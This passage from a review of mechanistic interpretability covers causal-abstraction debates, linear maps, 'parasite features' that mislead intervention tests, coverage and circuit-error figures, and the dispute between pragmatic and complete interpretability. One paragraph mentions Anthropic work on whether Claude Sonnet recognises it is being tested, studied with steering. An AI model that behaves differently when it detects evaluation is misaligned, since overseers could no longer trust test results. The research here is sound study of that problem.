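In their reply, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map gives control over the network's output. But they argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do on untried inputs. They cite research in which steps located with simple maps helped predict how language models would handle unusual versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

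Sutter, Minder and colleagues discuss restricting the map to weighted sums, known as linear maps. In the sentence task, these matched the algorithm well only in trained models, and the match improved roughly as the model's accuracy did. However, some networks may store information in ways that a linear map can't separate. This is a particular concern for networks that estimate distances, since Bhalla and colleagues found that a language model represents quantities such as years and temperatures on curves.

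*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if the network and the algorithm agree under interventions, this doesn't by itself show where in the network each step of the algorithm is represented. That requires a further claim linking each step to a particular part of the activations.

### Simple mappings can mislead too

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that linear maps can also find steps that a network doesn't use. In an example based on theirs, a language model has a unit g that is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman, but nothing later in the model uses this unit. Another unit, n, controls the verb. The model writes "is" if n is negative and "are" if it is positive. For a sentence about one person, n is −1. Now define two new variables:

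p = g

q = n − g

For a sentence about a man, p = −1 and q = 0. If we copy p from a sentence about a woman, p becomes 1 and q stays at 0. Converting back gives g = p = 1 and n = q + p = 1, so the model writes "are".

The model does not use gender to choose between singular and plural verbs, although the experiment seems to show that it does. The variables p and q are tied to both units in a way that makes changing the unused gender unit also change the unit that controls the verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

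A more plausible example comes from Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9, while adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If a variable stores whether to carry, copying it from the run on 18 + 11 to the run on 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear map for which this kind of copying worked well.

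They then removed the two dimensions of the activations that the map used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The supposed carry variable passed the alteration test but failed the removal test. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that another part of the model might have compensated for the removal, so the result doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions. But the researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than 10, which has nothing to do with carrying.

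An earlier dispute concerned a similar problem, in which copying an activation can affect the output through a normally inactive route. Critics argued that the resulting explanation misrepresents the network. According to Méloux and colleagues, defenders of the method replied that such an explanation can still be useful for prediction and control. The route matters to someone who wants to know how the model normally adds numbers, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to change the model's answer.

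The same problem could affect the test suggested earlier for DUSt3R, in which researchers would alter the camera pose that a probe reads and check whether the second view moves. The view might move because the alteration also affects another part of the activations that controls the view's position. Sutter, Yao and colleagues suspect that probes and sparse autoencoders can produce such errors. A convincing test would also remove the pose information, check whether the reconstruction fails, and repeat both changes on new kinds of scene.

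### How much do current accounts explain?

An account can pass these tests and still cover only a small part of what a network does. The few published figures on coverage measure different things, so they can't be combined into one percentage.

Researchers who used attribution graphs to study a language model estimated that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said this share was hard to quantify precisely, and it depends on what they found satisfying. The examples they chose to present were successes, so readers could easily overestimate how often the method works.

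A graph can also miss part of the calculation for a single prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a language model's MLPs with transcoders, the most likely next word stayed the same for only half of the test prompts. Cutting a graph down to a readable size loses more of the model's behaviour.

For a circuit, researchers can calculate an error rate:

circuit error = 1 − share of inputs on which the circuit gives the same output as the whole network

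An error of zero means that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on all the inputs tested, but not that anyone understands the circuit. All 85 circuits in the XOR network had an error of zero, but each had hundreds of possible interpretations on average. A circuit could also have a low error because it contains most of the network, so its size matters too.

Disabling heads in DUSt3R and VGGT showed that the heads matter, but it did not show how much of the reconstruction a description of matching would explain. Researchers could measure this by replacing the matching heads with a handwritten rule for finding matches and checking how accurate the camera poses remain. Olah and colleagues did something similar when they set the weights of curve detectors by hand.

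### Is full understanding necessary?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete description of a network or only for enough understanding to solve particular problems. Some have long pursued a complete description. Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes Chris Olah as one of the first to try systematically to understand all the pieces of a network.

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing practical problems and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem but are smaller and have a measurable result. It advises researchers to start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and to develop complicated ones only if these fail.

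*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes Anthropic's work on whether its model Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. Steering, a simple method that adds a chosen pattern to the model's activations, worked better than more complex methods. This is a good reason to try simple methods first, although one case doesn't show how often they are enough.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends trying to understand networks fully. It argues that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to find out what is going on, and that researchers have made considerable progress in finding circuits that are both simpler and more faithful to the network. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that even the most advanced AI systems can be made understandable, and its *intentional design* proposes using this understanding to steer how models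 learn. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these methods succeeding.

Critics of the pragmatic approach also object to judging research by its immediate usefulness. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that proxy tasks favour methods that improve a score over methods that produce understanding. Research into a network's internal workings has to compete with methods that treat the network as a black box and so avoid the overhead of studying its internals.

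Van Dijk and de Croon edited photographs, without tracing a circuit, and found that the depth-estimation network MonoDepth could miss objects that lacked a dark lower edge. An engineer who wants to prevent this failure may not need to know more. But van Dijk and de Croon had to suspect that shadows mattered before they could test for it. A complete description of the network could reveal such weaknesses before anyone thought to look for them, though current methods still seem far from providing one, judging by the available coverage figures.
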